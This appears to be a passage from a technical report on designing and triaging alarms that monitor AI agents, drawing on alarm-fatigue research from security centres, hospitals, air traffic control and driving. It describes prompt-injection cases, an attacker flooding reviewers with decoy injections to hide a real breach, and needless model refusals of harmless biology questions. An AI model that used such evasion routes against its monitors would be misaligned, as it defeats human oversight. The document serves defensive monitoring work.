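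A useful report gives the alarm's threshold, the false-alarm limit that threshold was meant to meet, and the false-alarm rate it produced on new tasks. It also gives the number of cases per task and the number of independent tasks behind each rate. The other figures to report depend on the alarm's target.

| Figure | Presence detector | Failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of threats caught, separately for successful and resisted ones | Share of failures of a named safeguard caught, separately with and without an attacker |
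| False-positive rate | Separate rates for ordinary clean cases and harmless look-alikes | Separate rates for clean cases and resisted threats |
| Precision | At the expected rate of threats | At the expected rate of failures |
| Calibration data | Number of independent tasks without a threat | Number of independent tasks without a failure, and how many of them contained a resisted threat |
| Timing | Share of threats caught before the model acts on them | Share of failures caught while someone can still prevent the harm |

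## What floods of true but unimportant alarms do to reviewers

A limit on false alarms does not reduce the number of correct alarms that call for no action. In the invented service with a million requests a day, about 970 of each day's correct alarms concern attacks that the model resisted, and only about 20 concern breaches. Research on whether correct but unimportant alarms wear down people's attention as much as false alarms do comes mainly from computer security, hospitals, air traffic control and driving.

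Statistics from these fields often count false alarms together with true but unimportant ones. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. Both can be right, because a monitor can correctly report a heart rate that nobody needs to act on.

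### Four years of alerts at one security centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the best count of such alarms in computer security, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They studied the security operations centre, the team that receives and investigates alerts, at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Its nine members protect a network with more than 17,000 active users. Between April 2018 and July 2022, their network monitoring program raised 115.6 million alerts. It averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, after the team had improved its rules and installed a router that blocks some attackers automatically.

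To find out which alerts belonged to successful attacks, the researchers used the forensic reports that the team's analysts write after each incident. An attack counted as successful if it seriously disrupted a system or left evidence of a compromise or a data leak. The reports cover 227 such attacks since 2002, 11 of which happened during the period the alert records cover. The researchers matched alerts to each attack by date and the network addresses of the attacker and the victim.

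They then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that compromised nothing | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The second row is the network equivalent of a resisted threat. The researchers counted an alert there if the router had blocked the source for matching a high-confidence attack pattern and they knew of no innocent explanation. A *benign trigger* is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate cause. About 2.7 million of these came from outside security firms testing the network's defences with the team's knowledge, and about 2.6 million were notices of logging failures, which were never warnings of an attack. Two analysts helped write rules for recognising benign triggers and counted only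 clear cases, so the figures for attempts and benign triggers are both minimums. The unknown alerts may include more of each, and possibly some attacks the team missed.

The 0.01% figure depends heavily on a single break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without it, the share would have been about one in a million.

In that November 2021 break-in, an attacker entered a database server at 3:42 a.m. through an account with no password. The entry itself set off no alert. Two minutes later the server began to scan other machines, which set off the first of the 1,101 alerts, and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. The team received 17,839 alerts that day, so about 94% concerned something else. Fewer analysts work at night, and the team discovers most attacks during working hours, so the delay of three and a half hours may not be due to alarm fatigue.

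In another of the 11 attacks, however, the team caught someone using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, even though the activity produced only one alert on a day with 24,921. The team had written a rule for exactly this behaviour after the monitoring program missed an earlier mining case. An important alert can therefore be noticed in a flood of others if it is specific enough.

The monitoring program's alerts led the team to seven of the 11 attacks. Users or outside parties reported the other four, which included a small data theft and a few phishing emails. A team can therefore receive far too many alerts and still get none about some successful attacks.

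Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to bring important alerts to the top. They ranked every type of alert by how often it occurred, with the rarest types ranked highest, and gave each machine a daily score:

rarity score = sum of the ranks of the different alert types on that machine that day

A thousand copies of a common alert add no more to this score than one copy. The victims' machines stood out in all three successful attacks from the later period. But three attacks is a small sample, the researchers picked this measure from several because it separated the groups well, and they don't report how many harmless machines an analyst would have to check to find those three attacks. The score also can't detect an attack that raises no alert.

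The site was also unusual because much of its network is open to researchers anywhere in the world, so it probably attracts more attempts than a company behind a strict firewall. The records leave out alerts from programs on individual machines. More importantly for alarm fatigue, the study counted alerts but did not time analysts' responses.

### Nurses' responses to patient monitors

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) timed responses to alarms at a children's hospital, filming 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Reviewers watched the recordings and classified each alarm. An alarm was *valid* if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and *actionable* if it was valid and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Subtracting the actionable share from the valid share gives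 the proportion of alarms that were correct but called for no action.

| Alarms about a patient's condition | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| Valid, no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

In the clearest case, heart-rate alarms in intensive care were correct 95.4% of the time but actionable only 1.0% of the time, so a more accurate monitor would hardly have reduced the number of needless alarms.

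The researchers then measured how long a nurse outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times in minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: modelled | Ward: median | Ward: modelled |
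|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

By the model's estimate, response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the ward's busiest group, nurses still answered many alarms promptly, and the median response time was the lowest of any group on the ward. But the slowest quarter of responses in that group took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest group.

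"Nonactionable" includes both invalid alarms and valid ones that needed no response, so the study can't show how much each kind slowed responses. In intensive care, about 72% of the nonactionable alarms about patients' conditions were valid, yet responses slowed at least as much as on the ward, where most were invalid. Valid alarms therefore probably contributed to the slowing, although the two units differed in many other ways.

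The slowdown may have causes other than fatigue. The sample was too small to adjust for a nurse's workload or a patient's illness. A nurse who had checked a restless child five times in an hour might reasonably wait before going back.

A larger study at the same hospital supports the idea that nurses use judgement. It used 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would double them in about five hours. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms might matter more than exposure over the past few hours.

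HealthDay reports that only 0.5% of the more than 11,000 alarms were actionable and that slow responses endangered no patients. That is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because only roughly 55 alarms were actionable. Even if slow responses caused harm in 5% of such cases, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no harm in 55 of them.

The hospital studies also show how a tired reviewer could corrupt the labels that developers use to improve an alarm. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* labels an alarm as actionable if staff carried out a relevant treatment within 15 or 30 minutes, depending on the treatment. This makes it practical to label huge numbers of alarms, but it treats an alarm that staff wrongly ignored as unimportant. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting alarms that should have led to action. If a company retrains an AI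 monitor on its reviewers' past dismissals, the monitor could likewise learn to suppress alarms that the reviewers wrongly dismissed.

### Controllers who have already acted

Air traffic controllers also receive many alarms that are correct but give them no new information. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, and 178 low-altitude warnings. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 44% of those for aircraft near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, meaning a breach of the required distance between aircraft.

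When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Counting these cases together with the unanswered alerts, the researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were valid by the system's rules but of no use. A year later, the same team's *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) counted only alerts that received no response as unnecessary, which gave 62% and 44%. The difference comes from alarms about a hazard that somebody is already dealing with. An alarm on an injection that the model is already refusing is of this kind. All these percentages come largely from the sectors and hours with the most alerts, so they may be higher than on an ordinary shift.

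Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that nuisance alerts might make controllers slower to react to real danger, but they did not test this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested it in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* by analysing radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, where 47% of alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond late, and their aircraft didn't lose safe separation more often.

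Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result is still important because controllers, unlike many reviewers, have another source of information. They watch the radar themselves and often act before the alert, so safety doesn't depend on how they feel about the alarm. A person who opens an AI agent's session only after an alarm has no such independent view, and may never see the session at all if they dismiss the alarm.

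### Slower responses and trust in silence

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on an alarm. *Compliance* is their willingness to respond when the alarm sounds. *Reliance* is their willingness to trust it to reveal threats, and so to relax when it is silent. In theory, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed threats mainly reduce reliance. A reviewer could therefore be slow to open alarms but still assume that every unflagged session is safe.

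A driving experiment provides the most direct comparison between false alarms and correct ones that need no action. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for 27 minutes with one of three collision warning systems or none. Every drive contained five emergencies and 12 minor hazards that needed no intervention. The accurate system warned only of the emergencies. The second also warned of the minor hazards, such as a parked vehicle adjusting its position. The third warned of the emergencies and gave 12 extra warnings unconnected to anything on the road. The second and third systems had the same precision, because five of the 17 warnings from each (29%) concerned an emergency.

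Drivers who had received unnecessary but understandable warnings braked more often in the first four emergencies than any other group. Those who had received random false alarms slowed down less than drivers with the accurate system and had to swerve more often. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.8 for the system with unnecessary warnings, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the one with false alarms. So we can't predict how people will treat an alarm from its precision alone.

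However, the groups didn't differ measurably in the fifth emergency, which developed very suddenly, and each group had only 16 drivers. As a rough test of reliance, Lees and Lee checked whether drivers with a warning system spent more time on a distracting touch-screen task, and found no sign that they did.

*Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016) similarly found, in a study of 80 drivers, that false alarms reduced compliance but unnecessary ones did not. The drop appeared with warnings that included a sound but not with purely visual ones. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites mixed results from simulator studies. False alarms reduced compliance in some, while in others compliance stayed about the same as the number of false alarms changed.

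Repetition may reduce the advantage of unnecessary alarms. In four simulator studies reported in *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, Kaß (2019) found that drivers' responses to such alarms weakened as they received more of them, though their acceptance of the whole system did not fall. This fits both sets of evidence, because Lees and Lee's drivers received warnings at nearly the rate of the busiest group in Bonafide and colleagues' study, but for less than half an hour, whereas nurses and security analysts work with their alarms for years.

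### Why important alarms go unanswered

People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to matter, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. If 1% of alarms are important and a person answers 1% of all alarms at random, they will answer only 1% of the important ones. In the invented service, where about 1% of alarms are breaches, a reviewer who did this would open one breach alarm every five days and miss about 99 others in that time.

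Few people choose at random which alarms to answer, as the nurses' fast responses to lethal heart rhythms show. But the overall response rate doesn't measure how well they choose. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms, which could reflect good judgement or a dangerous habit of ignoring alarms. A reviewer who opens 5% of alarms when 1% are important may be opening all the important ones or only a twentieth of them. To find out, an operator needs to know which alarms the reviewer opened and have someone examine a sample of the rest.

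Even alert reviewers miss alarms that they don't have time to read. Suppose each alarm in the invented service takes five minutes to review. The day's 1,989 alarms would take about 166 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. A team of five could review 480. If they picked these at random, they would find about five of the 20 breaches. If they worked through the alarms in order, the backlog would grow by about 1,500 a day, and after a week a new alarm would wait 22 days to be reviewed.

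The security team in Illinois faced this problem even though automatic blocking handled 44.9% of its alerts. About 13,800 a day remained. If all nine members had worked every day and done nothing else, they could have spent about 19 seconds on each alert.

Ndichu and colleagues include overload in their formal definition of alert fatigue. They measure fatigue by the false-positive rate, the share of alerts left undecided, and the decline in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Since they label alerts only as malicious or benign, a correct alert about a failed attack does not raise the false-positive rate. But it still takes up an analyst's time, so a centre could have no false alarms and still meet the other two conditions for fatigue.

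Alarms take time even when people dismiss them correctly. They interrupt other work, and Allendoerfer and colleagues note that people need a moment to get back into it afterwards. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

Under this pressure, people stop judging each alarm and start dismissing whole categories. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who write blanket suppression rules or look only at alerts that the software rates as severe. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses often silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off alarms without investigating the cause. Written guidance raised the share of effective responses only from 38.9% to 46.9%. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an extreme case from the 1990s, when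 accident investigators found that someone at an air traffic facility had muffled the low-altitude alarm's speaker with paper and masking tape.

The database break-in shows why dismissing a whole category of alerts is risky. Its first sign was a scanning alert, which an analyst might well have decided to ignore, since scanning accounted for at least 96.7% of the attack attempts that the router blocked. This alert differed from the usual ones because the scan came from one of the centre's own machines. But the centre's own security scanners had set off nearly 195,000 alerts, so the analyst also needed to know that this machine had no reason to scan anything.

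### What carries over to reviewers of AI alarms

The capacity calculation applies to any queue, whatever produces the alarms. An operator can estimate the review capacity needed before deployment from the expected number of alarms and the time each review takes. The psychological findings are harder to generalize because they depend on what people can see when an alarm arrives.

Lees and Lee's drivers kept trusting the unnecessary warnings because they could see what had caused them. A reviewer who receives only a score and a session number can't tell a resisted injection from a false alarm without opening the session, so both may feel like a waste of time. If the alarm showed the injected line next to the model's refusal, the reviewer could confirm within seconds that the detector was right and that nothing had happened. The driving studies suggest this would help preserve trust, but checking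 the alarms would still take time, and Kaß's results suggest the benefit might fade.

Unlike patients and aircraft, people who attack an AI system can set off alarms on purpose. Yang and colleagues report that the Illinois team was slow to discover some past attacks partly because intruders launched denial-of-service attacks to distract it from the actual compromise. An attacker could similarly distract the people who review a presence detector's alarms by sending crude injections that the model is certain to resist. Another 10,000 of these would add about 9,900 alarms to the invented service's 1,989, and the team of five would then review only 4% of the day's alarms instead of 24%. Rules that send different alarms to different places could reduce this load, provided they don't discard the successful attack along with the decoys.

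Some evidence about people who work with an AI system's alarms comes from medicine. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 patients whose doctors looked for growths in the bowel. In some examinations, the doctors used one of two AI detectors that mark suspicious spots on the screen. Both detectors had found every growth when tested on their own, but only the one with the lower false-positive rate, 0.6%, significantly improved the doctors' detection compared with working unaided. This fits the idea that needless alarms can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive detector. However, the two products may have differed in other ways, and a significant result for only one doesn't prove that it is better than the other. The needless alarms in this study were also false, rather than true but unimportant.

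Anthropic's paid testers did a task closer to supervising an agent, and they refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. But they were answering permission prompts, not alarms, so this drop doesn't show how people react to a detector that is usually right that an attack is present but rarely reports a breach.

An experiment could measure this. Each reviewer would receive the same number of alarms, including the same few breaches. The remaining alarms would be false for one group and attacks that the model had resisted for another. The researchers would compare how many breaches each group found and how quickly, early and late in a shift. Running the test with and without the model's reply in the alarm would show whether reviewers stay more attentive when they can understand an alarm's cause, as drivers did. To measure reliance, the researchers could plant breaches in sessions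 that raised no alarm and count how often reviewers checked those sessions.

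## Escalating each kind of alarm

Escalation means sending a flagged case to a more resource-intensive check or to a person, or intervening more strongly. How far to escalate depends on whether a safeguard failed and where the danger came from.

| What happened | Response it supports |
|---|---|
| An email contains an injected instruction, and the agent hasn't acted on it | Log it, watch the rest of the session, withhold risky tools, block the sender |
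| A user asks for malware and the model refuses | Log it and add it to the account's record |
| The model writes the malware, but an output filter blocks it | Save the exchange and look for the same weakness in other conversations |
| The agent forwards the invoices | Stop the task, cut off the agent's email access, trace what it sent and investigate |
| The agent weakens a machine's security with no attacker involved | Stop the task, restore the setting and look for similar sessions |

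Restricting an account makes sense only if the account is the source of the threat. When an injection arrives by email, the user is the intended victim, and suspending their account would not stop the sender. If an agent causes harm without an attacker, there is no hostile account to restrict.

A failure alarm supports stronger action, but it can be wrong. In the invented service, only about 20 of the failure detector's 1,020 daily alarms were correct, so cancelling every flagged task would ruin about 1,000 good ones. A reversible first step would be better, such as holding the agent's next action while a second check runs.

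Commercial alert lists don't always follow this logic. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* has separate alerts for jailbreak attempts that its filter blocked and those it detected but let through, but rates both medium severity. It also gives a medium rating to login credentials in a model's reply, although they may mean a breach has already happened. Access from Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address, gets a high rating. An analyst who works down the list by severity would look at an anonymous visitor before a possible leak of credentials.

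Military practice separates the two situations more clearly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 6510.01B* (2012), the US military's manual on handling cyber incidents, classifies an intrusion as an "incident" and a defeated attempt to break in as an "event", with a separate category for false alarms. If a case fits several categories, the intrusion takes precedence.

European law makes a similar distinction. The NIS2 Directive, a 2022 EU cybersecurity law, has one article on reporting significant incidents to national authorities and another on reporting threats and near misses. Reporting significant incidents is compulsory, but Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's copy of part of the directive, shows that reporting threats and near misses is voluntary. A near miss is similar to a resisted threat. Fraunhofer's *Near Miss* begins its definition with "an event that could have compromised"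 the security of data.

### A queue of 1,989 alarms

Suppose the invented service has enough reviewers for 200 cases a day. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates from experience that a ten-person security team can process about 300 alerts a day, so 200 would take about seven people. The presence detector raises about 1,989 alarms a day, of which about 20 involve failures. If the reviewers choose 200 at random, they will find about two failures on an average day and none on roughly one day in eight.

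Now suppose an automatic check first looks at what the model did in each flagged case. It keeps 90% of the failures and 5% of the other alarms:

failures kept = 0.90 × 20 = 18

other alarms kept = 0.05 × 1,969 ≈ 98

The reviewers receive about 116 cases and have time to read them all, so they find about 18 failures instead of two. The check wrongly dismisses the remaining two failures. These rates are plausible for a good check, since the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode dismissed about 95% of false alarms and 11% of correct alarms on overeager actions.

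The table shows what happens with other checks. When more than 200 cases remain, the reviewers again choose at random.

| Second check | Failures kept | Other alarms kept | Cases left | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,989 | 2 |
| Recognises attacks perfectly but ignores the outcome | 100% | 49% | 990 | 4 |
| Good outcome check | 90% | 5% | 116 | 18 |
| Keeps too many other alarms | 90% | 20% | 412 | 9 |
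| Loses more failures | 70% | 5% | 112 | 14 |
| Has both weaknesses | 70% | 20% | 408 | 7 |
| Can't tell failures from other alarms | 50% | 50% | 995 | 2 |

Even a perfect second presence detector would only double the number of failures found, because it would keep all 970 alarms on resisted attacks. Two-stage monitoring resembles the classifier cascades in misuse filters, but most of the gain here comes from using the second stage to check whether the safeguard failed, rather than checking again whether a threat is present.

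A check that keeps 90% of failures can also keep up to about 9% of the other alarms before the queue exceeds 200. Beyond that point, reviewers start to miss failures that the check passed on. An attacker could cause this with the flood of crude injections described earlier. If the check kept 5% of the 9,900 extra alarms, the queue would grow to about 611 cases and reviewers would find about six failures a day, compared with about one every three days without a check.

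The same reasoning applies to *control protocols*, which are rules for using an untrusted model. They send the most suspicious actions to trusted reviewers, whose time is scarce. If the suspicion score mostly tracks how dangerous the setting is, the reviewers will spend much of that time on cases the model handled well.

### Checking whether an attack worked

Network security has used outcome checks for more than twenty years. *Alert Verification* (Kruegel and Robertson, 2004) described them as a way to separate successful attacks from failed attacks and false alarms. The standard example is Code Red, a worm that exploited Microsoft's web server. An alert about Code Red attacking a Linux machine is correct, but the attack can't succeed.

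A *passive* check compares the attack with information collected earlier, such as which software each machine runs. It is fast and doesn't disturb the network, but the information may be out of date. An *active* check collects evidence after the alert. It might test whether the target has the weakness that the attack exploits, or log in and look for traces, such as the file with a known name that the Slapper worm left on machines it infected.

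Testing for a weakness shows whether an attack could have worked, while finding the worm's file is evidence that it did. Similarly, an AI operator can run the injected text through a copy of the model to see whether the model is susceptible, but only the reply and the record of tool calls show what happened in the user's session.

Kruegel and Robertson built their checks into Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. In a small test network, Snort raised 6,659 alerts, of which 24 concerned attacks that could succeed. With verification, it reported only those 24. They then exposed two deliberately vulnerable machines to the internet for 14 days. Verification marked as unsuccessful 98.0% of alerts on the Linux machine (161,166 of 164,415) and 99.5% on the Windows machine (78,785 of 79,198). About 260 alerts a day remained across the two machines, roughly what Wu and colleagues' ten-person team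 could process.

The researchers confirmed by hand that every attack marked unsuccessful had failed. But most of these attacks targeted services that the machines didn't run, so their failure was easy to confirm. An injection sent to an AI agent usually reaches a system that could follow it, so an operator can seldom dismiss it as easily.

Verification can also discard a real attack if the check wrongly finds that the target isn't vulnerable. Kruegel and Robertson considered ten combinations of correct and incorrect results from the detector and the check, and this was the only one in which verification made matters worse, though they thought it would be rare. Their system labeled cases it couldn't check "undetermined". Such a label would be useful for AI monitors too, because a missing log or an interrupted session doesn't show that the model resisted.

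### Reading the target's response

*ATLANTIDES* (Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle, 2007) describes an approach closer to reading a model's reply. The system learns what a server's normal responses look like. When an intrusion detector raises an alert about incoming traffic, the system holds the alert and examines the server's response. A normal web page suggests that nothing happened, whereas a table of passwords suggests that the attack worked. If the server doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the system passes the alert on, because the attack may have crashed it.

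The researchers paired it with Snort, which looks for known attack patterns, and with POSEIDON, which looks for unusual traffic. The table shows the number of false alarms before and after verification.

| Traffic | Snort | POSEIDON |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 599 → 5 | 15 → 0 |
| File transfer | 875 → 317 | 3,303 → 373 |
| Remote login | 391 → 6 | 63,776 → 56,885 |
| Email | None to remove | 6,476 → 2,797 |
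| A university's web server | Not compared | 1,683 → 774 |

Verification removed at least half of the false alarms in every test but one and didn't reduce the share of attacks detected. But *APHRODITE*, Bolzoni and Etalle's earlier account of essentially the same system with the same results, explains that they reported the lowest false-alarm rates they measured without losing detections. They could choose those settings because they knew which alerts were real. An operator has to set the threshold without knowing that, and may miss some attacks.

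The exception was remote login with POSEIDON, where false alarms fell by only 11%. Bolzoni and colleagues suggest that remote-login output varies too much for the system to learn what is normal. But with Snort, false alarms on the same kind of traffic fell by 98%. This may be because Snort detected only 27% of the remote-login attacks, while POSEIDON detected 95%, so the check had fewer true alarms to preserve with Snort. If so, verification is harder to tune when the first detector catches more attacks.

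A language model's output varies even more than a remote-login session's, so an unusual reply is probably a poor sign of failure. A better check would compare the reply and the tool calls with what the user asked for. It should use the system's record of actions, not the agent's account of them. In the invoice example, Tuesday's summary would look normal, but the log of sent mail would show the theft.

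Kruegel and Robertson warned that an attacker who has taken over a machine can erase the evidence before the check runs. They suggested holding back the suspicious traffic until the check finishes, which prevents the erasure but slows the service. An AI operator could similarly hold an agent's payments and outgoing messages while letting it continue to read and draft.

### Adding up weak alarms

A single weak alarm may not be worth investigating, but several about the same user or machine might be. *Risk-based alerting* gives each alarm a score, adds up the scores for each user or machine, and calls in a person only when the total passes a threshold. For example, a crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data could each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day may mean that malware has infected it and is sending files out.

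Security teams report large benefits. One said that the share of its alerts that were correct rose from 7% to 33%, and another that it had cut the number of alerts by 80%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, who collected these accounts, carried out what they describe as the first systematic test. They used eight sets of alerts from five environments and ranked alerts by combining five clues:

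- how severe the detection rule is
- how many alerts occur close together on the same machine
- how many different kinds of alert occur there
- how rare the kind of alert is
- how irregular its timing is

The combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. The researchers scored each set of alerts with weights learned from the other sets. In the two sets where attacks were rarest, the top 10% of alerts by combined score included 43 of 44 and 50 of 51 true alerts. The top 10% by severity would have included about 29 and 8.

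Even with good ranking, analysts still have many alerts to read. In the set with 44 true alerts, the top 10% was about 919 alerts, so an analyst would read about 21 for each true one. In the other set, the ratio was about four to one.

The variety of alerts on a machine was the most useful clue. Ranking by rarity did no better than chance on average. Yang and colleagues' rarity score had looked more promising at the supercomputing centre, perhaps because it also rose with variety. Ranking by rarity can fail badly when an attack sets off many alerts. In one of Uetz and colleagues' sets, attacks caused 98% of the alerts, and this ranking put most of those alerts at the bottom.

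Only one of the eight sets came from a real company network, and the attack there was simulated. The best version of the score also uses alerts that come after the one being scored, which means waiting about half an hour. Using only earlier alerts gives an immediate score but lowers the mean AUROC to 0.75. Risk-based alerting is therefore better suited to investigations than to stopping an agent that can send money within seconds.

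Uetz and colleagues counted an alert as true if an attack caused it, whether or not the attack succeeded. A high total is therefore still a threat alarm, though a stronger one. It can justify a closer look at an account or session, but it doesn't show that anything was breached. Uetz and colleagues didn't test whether analysts felt less fatigue or caught more attacks.

Some security products already add up alarms about language models. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* is a rule for Amazon's Bedrock service, where operators can set content filters called guardrails. Every ten minutes, the rule counts each user's violations over the past hour and sends an alert if there are at least two. Elastic advises analysts to check whether the user is testing a new model or policy, and to disable or limit the account during the investigation.

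Two violations is a low threshold for a busy service. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean requests, and each user of the invented service makes 50 requests in an hour of use. If the errors are independent, about one user-hour in 840 will contain two or more false flags, which means about 24 false alerts a day. But the errors probably won't be independent, because a security engineer or toxicologist may set off the same filter all day with innocent questions. Adding up those alarms makes them look more suspicious with every question.

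### Why threat alarms are worth keeping

Discarding every threat alarm that the outcome check dismisses would lose useful records, even if nobody reads the alarms individually. An operator may be tempted to do so if most threat alarms need no action. Bolzoni and colleagues' system discards them, and Kruegel and Robertson offer this as an option alongside lowering the alert's priority.

Failed attacks can reveal a campaign. Almost all the alerts on Kruegel and Robertson's two exposed machines concerned failed attacks, but together the alerts showed that the Slammer and Nachia worms were spreading. They also showed widespread scanning for proxy servers, which the researchers attributed to spammers looking for ways to send mail. Similarly, the same injected sentence in emails to 500 users would be evidence of an organised attack even if it failed every time. The operator could block the source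 before the attacker found a version that worked.

Without a count of threats, an operator also can't calculate the share that succeed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call reports of defeated attempts "critical" for measuring how well defences work. But the Joint Chiefs exclude ordinary viruses that antivirus software removes, presumably because reporting each one would add work but little information. An AI operator can avoid much of that work by having software count routine resisted attacks and group similar ones.

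Stored attacks are also useful for testing. A new model may follow injections that the old one resisted, and rerunning them before release would show which ones now work. An operator who had kept only the successful attacks would miss these new weaknesses.

Threat alarms can also help find failures that the outcome check missed. Bolzoni and colleagues describe an earlier alert classifier, ALAC, that regularly sent randomly selected alerts to an analyst instead of handling them itself. The invented service could do the same, because its reviewers have time for 84 more cases after reading the 116 that the check keeps.

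The check dismisses about 1,873 alarms a day, two of which are failures. Reviewers who read a random 84 of them each day would find about three failures a month. If the check dismissed ten failures a day instead, they would find about 13 a month. The sample would catch few of these failures, but it would show within weeks that the check had become much worse. The sample can't reveal failures that set off no threat alarm, including harm without an attacker, so the operator needs to sample unflagged sessions too.

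### Refusals as alarms

Some products raise an alarm when the safeguard has worked. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* covers requests that a guardrail has already stopped. The security company Tenable (2026) sells a detector that treats a model's refusal as a "high-fidelity" warning of an attack. Tenable argues that a determined attacker will reword a refused request and try again, so the refusal gives the operator a chance to intervene before an attempt succeeds.

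Refusals are a reasonable threat signal, and escalating on them uses a judgement the model has already made. But the signal disappears when an attack succeeds, because the model no longer refuses. When an account stops producing refusals, the user may have given up or may have found a way to make the model comply. A change from refusal to compliance on the same subject is therefore a better reason for urgent review than another refusal.

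Tenable acknowledges that models refuse for many reasons. Its detector ignores refusals caused by a missing ability, such as when someone asks a text-only model for a video. It combines the remaining refusals with evidence from the user's prompts and the agent's actions. The company publishes no precision or false-positive rate, so "high-fidelity" is hard to assess.

Needless refusals could make the signal much weaker for some users. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests. If that rate applied to a biologist's ordinary work and each refusal were independent, a biologist who asked 20 questions would have about a 62% chance of at least one refusal. A rule that opened an investigation after a single refusal would soon lead to investigations of most biologists who used the model for ordinary work.

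The harm can be more serious than a wasted review. Tenable describes one kind of refusal in which the user expresses sadness or suicidal thoughts and the model responds with compassion, sometimes directing the person to professional help. Tenable's product is meant to identify people who try to get around a model's safeguards, including potential "insider threats", so an employee in distress could become the subject of a security investigation. Such a case may need a person's attention, but it should go to someone trained to help, and no more of the conversation should be disclosed than necessary.

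An operator can limit these harms by making account restrictions harder to trigger than logging. A single refusal can be logged without further action. Repeated refusals can prompt an automatic check of the replies, which would show whether the user kept pursuing something dangerous or was rewording an ordinary question. Unless the check finds harm already under way, the operator should have a reviewer read the exchanges and give the user a way to appeal before suspending the account.
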